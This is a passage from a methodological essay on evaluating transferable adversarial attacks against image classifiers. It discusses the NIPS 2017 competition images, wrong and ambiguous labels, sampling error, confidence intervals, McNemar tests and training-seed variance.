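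The 78.2% is not comparable with the transfer rates in later papers. The organisers set the perturbation limit for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels out of 255, whereas many later papers always use 16. The score also mixes transfer with near-white-box success. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that most of the final defences built on its network, which was public by then, and TSAIL included that network among the eight it used to make its images. In the targeted track, TSAIL observed no transfer, so it optimised its images directly against common public models and won with 40.2%.

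Averaging over defences also hides large differences between attacks. The runner-up in the untargeted track scored 77.7%, only half a point below TSAIL. But the runner-up caused errors on at least 34.1% of images against every defence, while TSAIL's minimum was 13.6%.

### How easy the images are

The labelling procedure should give ordinary classifiers high clean accuracy, and published figures for two networks are consistent with this. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 on the DEV images. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a figure for its own Inception-ResNet-v2, probably also on DEV, since the organisers used that set in the development rounds. The latter paper also reports both networks' errors on what it calls the full ImageNet test set, presumably the 50,000 validation images.

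| Network | Clean accuracy, competition images | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Clean error, competition images | Clean error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.9% | 78.0% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 97.9% | 79.8% | 2.1% | 20.2% |

It is harder to tell whether accuracy is highest for networks that resemble the one that proposed the labels. The images are the usual input size for Inception networks, which suggests that one of them was used. But a network's predictions should match almost all the labels it proposed, and Inception-v3's predictions differ from 41 of the 1,000 labels. Either another network proposed the labels or something else explains the mismatches, such as different weights, different cropping, or corrections by the checkers. Inception-v3 also gains no relative advantage on the competition images, where the other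 network is 2.0 points more accurate, compared with 1.8 points on ImageNet.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a rough check on how well other designs classify the clean images, since a target's error rate under a weak attack is an approximate upper limit on its clean error rate. Under I-FGSM, the error rate is 7.5% for the transformer ViT and 5.9% for HGD, the denoising defence TSAIL used to win the defence track. ViT did not exist in 2017 and has a very different design from the Inception networks, so the images seem to be easy for accurate classifiers in general.

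These low ceilings make it more puzzling that the error rate of the adversarially trained network in that benchmark never fell below 38.4%. If mistakes on clean images explain this, the network misclassifies more than a third of a set on which other models make few errors, and it would probably do even worse on ordinary validation images. That is possible if training for robustness greatly reduced the network's accuracy, but the explanation is somewhat less likely for these easy images than for a random sample.

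The choice of images can greatly change how robust a network looks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested its Inception-ResNet-v2 on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with perturbations of up to 16/256, and found an error rate of 27.0% under the strongest of the transferred attacks. In the first round of the NIPS 2017 competition, the same network had an average accuracy of 95.3%, or an error rate of 4.7%. These error rates differ by 22.3 percentage points, and the network's clean error rates on the two image sets differ by 18.1 points. If the network also misclassified under attack every image it had misclassified clean, its target-correct rates (the error rates on images it had classified correctly clean) were about 8.5% and 2.7%. The remaining difference could have several causes, since the competition averaged over many attacks and used smaller perturbations on most batches.

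Clean accuracy on the DEV images is high, which keeps the bounds on the target-correct rate narrow. A paper that reports only a plain error rate therefore loses little precision if its targets are accurate. But the DEV images are easy, and as with a panel filter, this probably makes the target-correct rate lower than it would be on a random sample of the images a model gets right.

### Samples from the validation set

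Many studies sample ImageNet's validation images instead of using the NIPS 2017 set. Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 images "belonging to the 1000 categories", which suggests one per category. This would give each class equal weight, but with only one photograph to represent it. The competition's procedure, as the organisers describe it, doesn't fix the number of images per class. Because all seven of Dong and colleagues' networks had to classify each chosen image correctly, a difficult class can be represented only by one of its easier photographs.

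*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) follows the same convention, using 1,000 validation images that its models classify with "nearly 100%" accuracy. As in Lin and colleagues' study, this leaves a small floor under the measured success rate, though its exact size is unknown. The floor may be higher for the seven defences that the paper also tests.

Other studies, such as TA-Bench, use 5,000 validation images. *NAT* (2025), which presents an attack on individual neurons of the source model, reuses a fixed subset from earlier work. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* selected 5,000 images that the classifier under test classified correctly.

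Its results also show how such a filter can fail when a defence processes the images first. ResNet-50 had 100% clean accuracy by construction, but this fell to 92.8% with JPEG compression before the network and to 92.5% with random resizing and padding. An attack that did nothing would therefore have an error rate of more than 7% against either defended version. The experimenter has to apply the filter to the whole defended system, not just to the network inside it.

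| Image set | How an image qualifies | Error rate of an attack that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 images | A classifier proposes the label and a person accepts it | About 2% to 4% on the two networks above |
| Validation images with a panel filter | Every model in the panel is right | Zero for those models, unknown for any added later |
| Validation images without a filter | Random draw | About 20% to 22% on the two networks above |

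### What reuse buys

A small set saves a great deal of computation. TSAIL's winning untargeted attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch of 100 images on the competition's machines. At that speed, running one attack with one group of settings takes about 70 minutes for 1,000 images and almost 59 hours for all 50,000 validation images. Hardware has improved since 2017, but attacks have also come to use more computation. The targeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues run for 300 steps, compared with 10 for TSAIL's untargeted entry.

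Using the same images also allows paired comparisons. Suppose attack A fools a target on 600 of 1,000 images and attack B on 620. If B fools the target on all of A's 600 images and on 20 more, B is almost certainly better. Two equally good attacks would each succeed on about half of the images where they disagree, so B would have only about a one in a million chance of succeeding on all 20. If B instead succeeds on only 420 of A's images and on 200 others, the attacks disagree on 380 images, which split 200 to 180. Two equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

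The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the result for each image to tell the cases apart. Papers that publish only percentages lose most of the benefit of pairing. A researcher can recover that benefit by rerunning the older attack, if the preprocessing and the target's weights are also the same.

### Tuning on the test images

The competition organisers kept the development images (DEV) separate from the scoring images. Later researchers mostly report results on DEV. Anyone who chose an attack's step size on DEV in 2017, as the organisers intended, and then published a transfer rate on DEV was testing on the images used for tuning.

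Some settings from the competition are still used. TSAIL's untargeted attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. Wang and colleagues use the same schedule at the competition's largest limit, 16/255, as does *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*. The momentum attack is also the default starting point for several categories of attack in the benchmark, so any error in measuring its advantage would have spread widely. That advantage seems unlikely to be a quirk of the DEV images, since Dong and colleagues also found a clear advantage on 1,000 validation images. Small gains measured only on DEV don't have this additional support.

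Choosing the best of many settings produces an apparent gain even if all of them are equally good. Some sampling error affects every setting equally, because some samples contain more fragile images, and it cancels when a researcher compares settings on the same images. The rest is specific to each setting. If it is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 equally good settings will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 100 will look about 2.5 points better.

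Similar settings usually succeed on many of the same images, so the real effect should be smaller than in this calculation. The effect still favours the new method, because researchers usually tune their own attack and run older ones with default settings. The same selection can happen across a field if many groups try ideas on one set of images and publish those that beat the previous best. Some of the reported progress will then come from chance features of that set.

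Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this kind of overfitting in ordinary image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images, but models with higher accuracy on the old set had an even larger advantage on the new one. If the later models had gained mainly by fitting the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk. The result therefore suggests that the new images were harder, and that years of reusing the old ones had little effect on the ranking of classifiers.

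This is only indirect evidence about attacks. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images and DEV has 1,000, so chance features matter more on DEV. Changing an attack's settings also takes little compute, whereas each new classifier needs a full training run.

The FINAL set offers a fairly direct test of overfitting to DEV, because the organisers collected both sets in the same way. A researcher could run a series of attacks from 2017 to 2026 on both sets, with the published settings, and compare the gain from each attack to the next. Smaller gains on FINAL would point to overfitting. Researchers have already made some use of the FINAL images, though. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) used a 5,000-image competition test set to show that its method raised TSAIL's average success against three leading defences from 33.57% to 39.59%. Still, fewer researchers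 have used FINAL than DEV, so attacks should be less tuned to it.

Reusing the same target models is a separate problem that new images don't solve. The Inception-ResNet-v2 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had an average accuracy of 95.3% in the first round, when attackers did not have its weights. In the final round, after its release, the corresponding baseline scored 77.3%, and at least one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The images and competing attacks had also changed, but direct attacks on the released network probably explain much of the drop. Researchers who report attack results on the same few public networks year after year have a similar opportunity to adapt to their targets.

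### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Every success count comes from comparing predictions with labels, and some labels are wrong. A wrong label's effect on the count depends on whether the target model also predicts that label.

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf but is labeled "husky". If the target predicts "wolf" on the clean image, that prediction counts as an error. The plain error rate then counts the image as a success for any attack that does not change the prediction. A target-correct or panel filter removes the image.

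If a picture of a wolf is mislabelled "husky" and the target also predicts "husky", the image passes every filter. If an untargeted attack then changes the prediction to "wolf", the experimenter counts a success, even though the model now classifies the image correctly. Machine labelling makes this case more likely, because the labeller and the target may confuse the same classes, and a tired checker may accept a plausible label.

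Clean accuracy gives only partial information about how many labels are wrong. Predictions from the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 differed from the labels on about 2.1% of the competition images. Some of those differences must be the network's mistakes, so wrong labels of the "wolf" kind should affect at most about 2% of the set. The 2.1% excludes images where the network predicted the same wrong label.

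Correcting a share w of the labels can change an error rate by at most w, because each corrected image adds or removes at most one error. It can change the difference between two attacks' error rates by up to 2w. On the mislabelled wolf, one attack may produce "wolf" while the other leaves the prediction at "husky". Correcting the label then moves the success from the first attack to the second. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a lead of less than two percentage points could in principle reverse, although real corrections would mostly affect both attacks in similar ways.

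Ambiguous images are a different problem, because the label is valid but other labels would be too. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the people who checked ImageNet's labels had to validate one proposed label for each image. Someone asked whether "keyboard" fits the desk photograph will reasonably accept it, and the procedure doesn't record the monitor. The competition's hand check also started from a proposed label, so it could let ambiguous images through too.

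An untargeted attack can succeed on such an image by moving the prediction from one visible object to another. This probably affects weak attacks most, since the second object may already have the second-highest score. In the following invented example, the target classifies all 1,000 clean images correctly, and 100 of them show a second valid object.

| Attack (invented data) | Label changes on the 100 ambiguous images | Of these, changes to another valid label | Label changes on the other 900 | Reported rate | Rate without valid answers |
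|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 30 | 140 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Strong | 95 | 20 | 705 | 80.0% | 78.0% |

The ambiguous labels add three percentage points to the weak attack's rate and two to the strong attack's. The strong attack's rate is 4.0 times the weak attack's as reported and 4.6 times after the correction.

To make this correction on real images, an experimenter needs every valid label for each image. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* describes a way to collect these labels and applies it to 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Untrained annotators can't choose among 1,000 classes, so they were given a short list of candidate labels for each image and picked one for every distinct object in it. With these annotations, an experimenter can count a success only when the prediction falls outside the set of valid labels, so a switch from "keyboard" to "monitor" no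 longer counts when the image contains both.

A random sample of 1,000 validation images would include only about 200 of the 10,000 annotated images. A researcher who wants the stricter criterion should therefore sample from the annotated images, which include enough for one per class, or five per class for a 5,000-image set. Targeted attacks need the correction less, because a second valid label matters only if it is the target class. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a target class that is not on the image's list of valid labels.

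## Which images are drawn, and how many

Even with perfect labels, a transfer rate depends on which images the experimenter draws. Two laboratories could each pick 1,000 images at random from the same pool, run the same attack on the same models, and get different rates, because the attack transfers on some images and not on others. A formula gives the typical size of that difference, and one large study measured it directly.

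### Ten thousand draws from one pool

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak and colleagues (2021) first narrowed the ImageNet validation set to the 19,025 images (38%) that all seven of their models classify correctly. Five of the models are convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two are vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). Each model served as both a source and a target.

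Every image was attacked with three methods. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is an iterated gradient attack, and MI-FGSM is its momentum version. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, penalises large perturbations and so tends to change the image less. The perturbation limit was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. Of the adversarial images made on ViT-L, 34.2% of those made with PGD fooled AlexNet, compared with 12.5% for CW and 93.9% for MI-FGSM.

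Ozbulak and colleagues tested the image on the target model after every step of the attack and counted a success if it fooled the model at any step. In a blind transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target and has to send one finished image, which may fail even if an earlier version would have worked. The reported rates therefore somewhat overstate blind transfer, but they can still show how images differ.

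With a result stored for every image, the researchers could imitate many small studies. They drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025, calculated the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. Their headline finding is that the rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between draws. This matches the supplement's results for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the lowest draw gave 38.7%, the highest 51.2% and the average draw 44.7%. (The supplement contains a few slightly larger gaps, up to 13.6 points from AlexNet to SqueezeNet.)

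The 12.5-point gap, which would be enough to make a mediocre attack look like a leading one, is between the highest and lowest of 10,000 results. The extremes of that many draws lie far apart even when nothing unusual is going on.

### How far apart the extremes should be

The calculation in this subsection is not in the paper. If an attack transfers on a share p of a pool of M images, and an experimenter draws n of them without replacement, the standard error of the measured rate is

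√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((M − n)/(M − 1))

The standard error is the typical distance between a draw's rate and the rate for the whole pool. For ViT-B to ViT-L, p is 44.7%, n is 1,000 and M is 19,025, which gives a standard error of 1.53 percentage points. Rates from repeated draws are nearly normally distributed. Among 10,000 values from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest is equally far below it. The highest and lowest rates should therefore be about 7.7 standard errors apart, or 11.8 points for this pair.

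The next table applies the same arithmetic to all seven model pairs for which Ozbulak and colleagues give the extremes. All rows are for PGD.

| Source → target | Average rate | Reported gap between extreme draws | Gap expected from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7% | 12.5 points | 11.8 points |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 12.3 | 11.1 |
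| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6% | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 12.7 | 10.6 |

On average, sampling error accounts for about 90% of the reported gap. A coin with a 44.7% chance of heads, tossed 1,000 times in each of 10,000 trials, would give nearly the same spread.

The formula already includes real differences between images, so they do not explain the remaining 10%. For a given attack and pair of models, each image in the pool either transfers or does not. The draws vary only because each contains a different mix of the two kinds, and the size of that variation depends on p, n and M, not on why some images transfer. The remaining point or so must therefore come from some detail of the procedure or the reporting, and it is small enough to ignore.

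The row for another attack, CW from ViT-L to AlexNet, is harder to explain. The transfer rate averages 12.5% and ranges from 6.1% to 18.2%, a gap of 12.1 points where the formula predicts about 8. A draw at 6.1% would be six standard errors below the average, which should practically never happen in 10,000 simple random draws.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates also grows with the number of draws, so it doesn't depend only on the images. For ViT-B to ViT-L, the expected gap would be 7.7 points with 100 draws and 14.9 with a million. A reader comparing two papers needs the typical difference between two draws instead. If two laboratories each drew 1,000 images from this pool, their rates would differ by 1.7 points on average, and by no more than 4.2 points in 95% of cases.

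### Fragile images

The title's claim that image selection matters heavily is true in another sense. A non-random choice of images, or a pool containing unusually easy or hard ones, can change the rate much more than sampling error would.

Ozbulak and colleagues identified easy images by altering each one without an attack. They used uniform noise, Gaussian noise and an equal brightening or darkening of all pixels (which they call a change in contrast), all within the same limit of 38/255. These changes altered at least one model's label on 9,615 of the 19,025 images, or just over half. All seven models had classified those images correctly before the changes, so the panel filter had left many fragile images in the pool.

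The definition of a fragile image is broad, though, because Ozbulak and colleagues redrew the noise several times if it had no effect and tried every brightness shift within the limit. An image also counted as fragile even if only one weak model's label changed. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's label on 7,027 images but ViT-L's on only 544, so far fewer images would probably have counted as fragile without SqueezeNet in the panel.

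Still, the split predicts transfer well. PGD attacks made on ViT-L fooled AlexNet on 55.2% of the fragile images and 12.7% of the others. With CW, the rates were 23.0% and 1.9%. With MI-FGSM, which succeeds on nearly everything at this limit, they were 97.7% and 90.1%.

For PGD, the overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups. If f is the share of fragile images in a set, then

rate = f × 55.2% + (1 − f) × 12.7%

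In the full pool, the fragile share f is 50.5%, which gives the overall transfer rate of 34.2%. With the same attack and models, the rate would be 25.5% on a set with 30% fragile images and 42.5% on a set with 70%. A random draw of 1,000 images from one pool will hardly ever have a fragile share that far from 50.5%. But two papers that collect images by different rules could easily have shares that differ this much, and neither paper's confidence interval would reflect the difference.

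### The ratio Q

Noise tests take many predictions per image. Ozbulak and colleagues also propose a cheaper indicator that needs only the clean prediction:

Q = second-highest class probability / highest class probability

If a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to its top class and 0.45 to the runner-up, Q is 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, Q is about 0.01. A high Q means that the top two classes are nearly tied, so a small change to the image may be enough to change the predicted label.

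The next table shows transfer from ViT-L to AlexNet for images grouped by Q. The lowest and highest tenths contain 1,904 images each.

| Attack | All images | Lowest tenth of Q | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.2% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 30.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% |
| CW | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 94.2% | 80.6% | 83.2% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 98.9% |

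With PGD, the transfer rate is 1.7% in the lowest tenth and 88.2% in the highest. Sampling error for groups of this size is at most about one percentage point, so the difference reflects real variation between images. The difference is smaller between the two transformers, where PGD from ViT-L to ViT-B succeeds on 52.6% of the lowest tenth and 86.0% of the highest.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, another 2021 paper by Ozbulak and colleagues, found that 71% of the adversarial images that transferred were classified as one of the five classes that ranked highest for the clean image. Untargeted transfer thus mostly moves an image to a class that was already a close competitor. This helps explain why Q works, since a high Q means that the closest competitor was very close. Many of these errors were also between similar classes, so a test set full of high-Q images may give a high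 transfer rate made up largely of minor confusions.

### Does removing the extremes help?

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out images at both ends of the Q scale to make results more stable. Without the lowest and highest quarters, the gap between extreme draws reportedly fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points for transfer from ViT-B to ViT-L, and from 12.3 to 7.6 points for transfer from ViT-L to AlexNet.

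Sampling theory predicts a much smaller improvement. Each image with a middling Q still either transfers or doesn't, and about 30% to 42% of them transfer in these two cases, so the standard error hardly changes. Drawing 1,000 images from the remaining 9,511 should give gaps of about 11.4 and 10.6 points. For the pair of transformers, 7.6 points is 5.1 standard errors, roughly the gap that 100 draws would produce, but the supplement reports 10,000 draws for every group. I can't tell what caused the difference without the code or the individual draws, but I would not expect another laboratory to get a reduction this large.

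Trimming also changes what the rate measures, because it excludes the attack's results on the easiest and hardest images.

An experimenter can use Q without discarding any images by fixing how many come from each part of the scale, for example 250 from the lowest quarter, 500 from the middle half and 250 from the highest quarter. This prevents the sample from containing mostly easy images by chance. For PGD from ViT-L to AlexNet, the rates in the table imply that this would lower the standard error from about 1.50 to 1.28 points. This modest 15% reduction is equivalent to using nearly 1,400 images instead of 1,000, and it requires only one prediction per candidate image. Most of the sampling error remains because Q doesn't determine whether a particular image transfers.

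### Many perturbations of one image

Another way to get more data is to make several adversarial versions of each image. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much those versions differ. They trained a source network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images with HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the boundary between two predicted classes. Finally, they trained 100 target networks that differed from the source only in their random starting weights.

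On average, an adversarial example fooled 8% of the 100 target networks. This share had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across all 100,000 examples, but only 2 points on average among examples made from the same image. Some images gave examples that fooled many networks, most gave examples that fooled almost none, and the choice of perturbation made little difference.

The 100,000 examples therefore carry little more information about the average than 1,000 would. If they were independent, the standard error of the 8% would be 0.18/√100,000, or 0.06 percentage points. Since almost all the variation lies between images, a better estimate is 0.18/√1,000, or 0.57 points, ten times larger.

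On CIFAR-10 the perturbation mattered more. With larger networks and 100 images, the standard deviation was 0.19 within an image and 0.45 overall. With only 100 images, by the same reasoning, the reported average transfer of 36% has a standard error of about four points, even though it summarises 10,000 adversarial examples and a million predictions.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't know in advance whether a particular image will fool a particular target, and that transfer is therefore a smaller threat than people assume for attackers who can't risk failing. For measurement, their results mainly show that images are the unit to count. They make the same point when they warn that different test images can give "vastly different" rates for the same two models.

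### Intervals for 100, 1,000 and 5,000 images

A reader can calculate a rough confidence interval from just a published rate and the number of images. The usual formula, called the Wald interval, is the rate ± 1.96 standard errors. It works well for mid-range rates but badly near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 1,000 images, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be above zero.

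The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 0.4% for no successes in 1,000 attempts, and from 0.1% to 0.9% for three. The true targeted rates on defended models in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues could therefore be several times higher than the near-zero rates measured, though still very low.

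| Number of images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval around 50% | Standard error at 10% | 95% interval around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40.4% to 59.6% | 3.0 points | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 0.9 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 48.6% to 51.4% | 0.4 | 9.2% to 10.9% |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it requires four times as many. At a transfer rate of 50%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point requires about 9,600 images.

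A hundred images can be enough to show that one attack beats another if the gap is large. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests attacks on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, with 100 images per target. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of its method succeeded on 64.0% of images, with a Wilson interval from 54.2% to 72.7%. The best earlier attack reached 20.0%, with an interval from 13.3% to 28.9%, so chance in the choice of images can't explain the lead. On two other models the lead was only one percentage point, and the paper advises caution there.

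Many transfer studies report no confidence intervals. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, a 2026 study of transfer on CIFAR-10, is unusual in listing the lack of confidence intervals and repeated seeds among its limitations, and it gives hardware and time as the reasons. Those reasons apply to repeated training, but not to a Wilson interval, which can be computed on a calculator.

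These intervals describe only the uncertainty from drawing different images in the same way. They don't account for a biased collection rule, wrong labels or a different denominator. The n used to calculate them should be the rate's denominator, which may be smaller than the number of images in the study. If a study of 1,000 images has 200 white-box successes, a transfer rate conditional on those successes has an n of 200.

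### Two attacks on the same images

Most papers compare a new attack with an old one on the same images to show that the new one is better. Checking whether the attacks' separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this pairing, so the right test uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds.

Let b be the number of images on which only the old attack fools the target, and c the number on which only the new one does. McNemar's test compares these two counts:

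z = (c − b)/√(b + c)

If the attacks are equally good, z is beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose an old attack fools the target on 55% of 1,000 images and a new one fools it on 57% of the same images. Then the images on which only the new attack succeeds outnumber those on which only the old one succeeds by 20, regardless of how many images the two attacks differ on.

| Case (invented data) | Only old attack succeeds | Only new attack succeeds | Both succeed | z |
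|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks disagree on 200 images | 90 | 110 | 460 | 1.4 |
| Attacks disagree on 40 images | 10 | 30 | 540 | 3.2 |

If two attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six with 200 disagreements and about twice in a thousand with 40. Treating the two rates as coming from separate samples gives z = 0.9 in both cases and misses the clear result with 40 disagreements. Depending on how many images the attacks disagree on, the same two percentages can give a z anywhere from 0.7 to 4.5. The lead is significant at the 5% level only if they disagree on at most 104 images.

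Real attacks probably agree quite often on which images they succeed or fail on. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports that the difficulty of transfer varies strongly between images, and that hard images stay hard across attacks. Pairing helps most in this situation. The paper also reports that the best source model for a given target was the best choice on only about 60% of images, so two attacks that use different source models may disagree more than two that use the same one.

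In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their attack on deepfake detectors with earlier ones using an exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the probability of the observed split directly. This is safer than the normal approximation when there are few disagreements. Because they ran several tests, they also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Without a correction, 20 independent comparisons between equally good attacks have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that passes the 5% threshold. The correction orders the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the attacks are equally good). It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, then loosens the threshold for each one that follows.

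Researchers can use the same formula to choose a sample size before running an experiment. If two attacks will disagree on about 10% of images, detecting a true lead of one percentage point with 80% probability takes roughly 7,800 images. With 4% disagreement, it takes about 3,100. A study with 1,000 images is likely to miss a lead that small.

A significant result from a paired test applies only to images like those in the sample. Pestana, Liu and colleagues warn in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* that the relative performance of two algorithms can depend on the data set. Suppose that attack A succeeds on 60% of fragile images and 20% of the others, while attack B succeeds on 55% and 30%. If half the images are fragile, B leads overall, 42.5% to 40%. If 80% are fragile, A leads, 52% to 50%. With enough images, McNemar's test would find a significant difference in both cases,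 favoring B in the first and A in the second.

### Why more target models don't multiply the sample

An experimenter who tests 1,000 adversarial images on ten target models gets 10,000 predictions. These predictions are not independent, because an image that fools one target is more likely to fool another, so the formulas above are not valid with n = 10,000.

If the targets have similar transfer rates, and the average correlation between two targets' results on the same image is ρ, then m images tested on T targets are worth about

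m·T/(1 + (T − 1)·ρ)

independent predictions. With ρ = 0 this is m·T, and with ρ = 1 it is just m, however many targets there are.

Katzir and Elovici's digit experiment gives a rough value for ρ. The variance of a yes-or-no result with an average of 8% is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074, and the variance between adversarial examples was 0.18² = 0.032, so ρ is about 0.44. More target networks of the same kind would therefore add little after the first few. With 1,000 images, five targets would be equivalent to about 1,800 independent predictions, ten to about 2,000 and a hundred to about 2,200.

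Their targets all shared one architecture, and a more varied group should have a lower ρ. When Katzir and Elovici replaced the target networks with random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, the correlation between how well an example transferred to the networks and how well it transferred to the forests was only 0.24.

The choice of n matters for the NIPS 2017 competition, where half a point separated the two best untargeted attacks over 5,000 images and 105 defences. Each score would have a standard error of 0.06 points if all 525,000 predictions were independent, and 0.58 points if the defences always agreed with one another. A half-point lead would be far too large to attribute to chance in the first case, but well within chance for unpaired samples in the second. The actual standard error is somewhere between these values, but can't be calculated from the published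 totals. A researcher with the full results could average over the defences for each image, then compare the two attacks across the 5,000 image scores. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas and colleagues similarly base their intervals on the number of images rather than on a pool of trials three times as large.

Averaging in this way accounts for the sampling of images but treats the target models as fixed. A claim that an attack transfers better to unfamiliar models extends to models the experimenter didn't test, so the targets are also a sample, and usually a small one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* covers an unusually large set of 60 detectors, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target. But each detector appears in 118 of those pairs, and one odd detector can affect all of them. The study therefore uses a detector-level jackknife, which leaves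 out one detector at a time with all its pairs, recalculates the result, and derives the standard error from how much the 60 recalculated results vary.

For a plain average over T targets, the jackknife standard error is s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the rates across targets. With 12 targets whose rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 5.8 points. Testing more images on the same 12 models would barely reduce it.

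## Random seeds and repeated attempts

The source model is also a sample, usually of just one trained network. The random seed determines choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the images. Two networks with the same architecture, training data and clean accuracy can therefore have different decision boundaries, and adversarial images generated from them can transfer at different rates. The attack may also involve random choices.

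### What changes between runs

A "mean over five runs" can cover very different amounts of this randomness, depending on what the experimenter changed between runs.

| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | What the spread describes |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's random start or random image transformations | Images, source and target | Luck within the attack |
| The randomly drawn target class | Images, source and target | Easy and hard choices of class |
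| The source's training seed | Images, target and attack settings | Other training runs of the source |
| The target's training seed | The finished adversarial images | Other training runs of the target |

Some attacks involve no randomness. I-FGSM starts at the clean image and follows the gradient, so a rerun on the same source gives the same adversarial images, apart from small numerical differences. PGD often starts from a random point near the clean image, but the version in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* starts at the clean image, so only the class is chosen at random.

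Other attacks make many random choices in a single run. The input-diversity attack randomly resizes the image before computing a gradient. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, set the probability of resizing at each step to 80%. Over dozens of steps, much of this randomness probably averages out, so separate runs should give similar results.

Close agreement between runs that differ only in the attack's random seed can be misleading. Suppose an attack transfers on 50% of 1,000 images, and a fifth of the variance in individual results comes from the attack's own randomness. Across reruns on the same images and source model, the transfer rate would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the mean of five reruns would have a standard error of 0.3 points. A paper could then report 50.0 ± 0.3%, but the ± 0.3 would not include variation from the choice of images or the training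 of the source model.

Rerunning an attack with one downloaded source model doesn't show how well the attack would transfer from another training run of that model, because every rerun uses the same weights. If their gradients happen to transfer unusually well, all the results will be too high. Averaging the results of ten studies doesn't remove the error from the training seed if they all used the same ResNet-50 file.

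A downloaded model also fixes when training stopped. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 sources on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. Transfer peaked just after they cut the learning rate (the size of each training update) at epoch 50, and later declined. A source from epoch 54 had an average transfer rate of 70.2% over ten targets, compared with 56.1% for a fully trained one. Rerunning the attack on the same model can't reveal this difference, which isn't random.

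### Many images, one source

Suppose an experimenter trains k source models with different seeds and attacks the same n images on each. The variance of the mean transfer rate is

image variance/n + seed variance/k + interaction/(nk)

and the standard error is its square root. The image variance measures how much images differ in how easily they transfer, averaged over sources. The seed variance measures how much the sources differ in their overall rates. The interaction covers the remaining variation, such as an image that transfers from one source but not from another with the same overall rate.

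For a 50% transfer rate, the variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Assume that this is all image variance, with no interaction, and that the seed standard deviation is two percentage points, which gives a seed variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. With one source model, the standard errors are

1,000 images: √(0.25/1,000 + 0.0004) = 2.55 points

5,000 images: √(0.25/5,000 + 0.0004) = 2.12 points

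Using five times as many images reduces the standard error by only a sixth. Adding more sources can bring it below two points, which no number of images can do.

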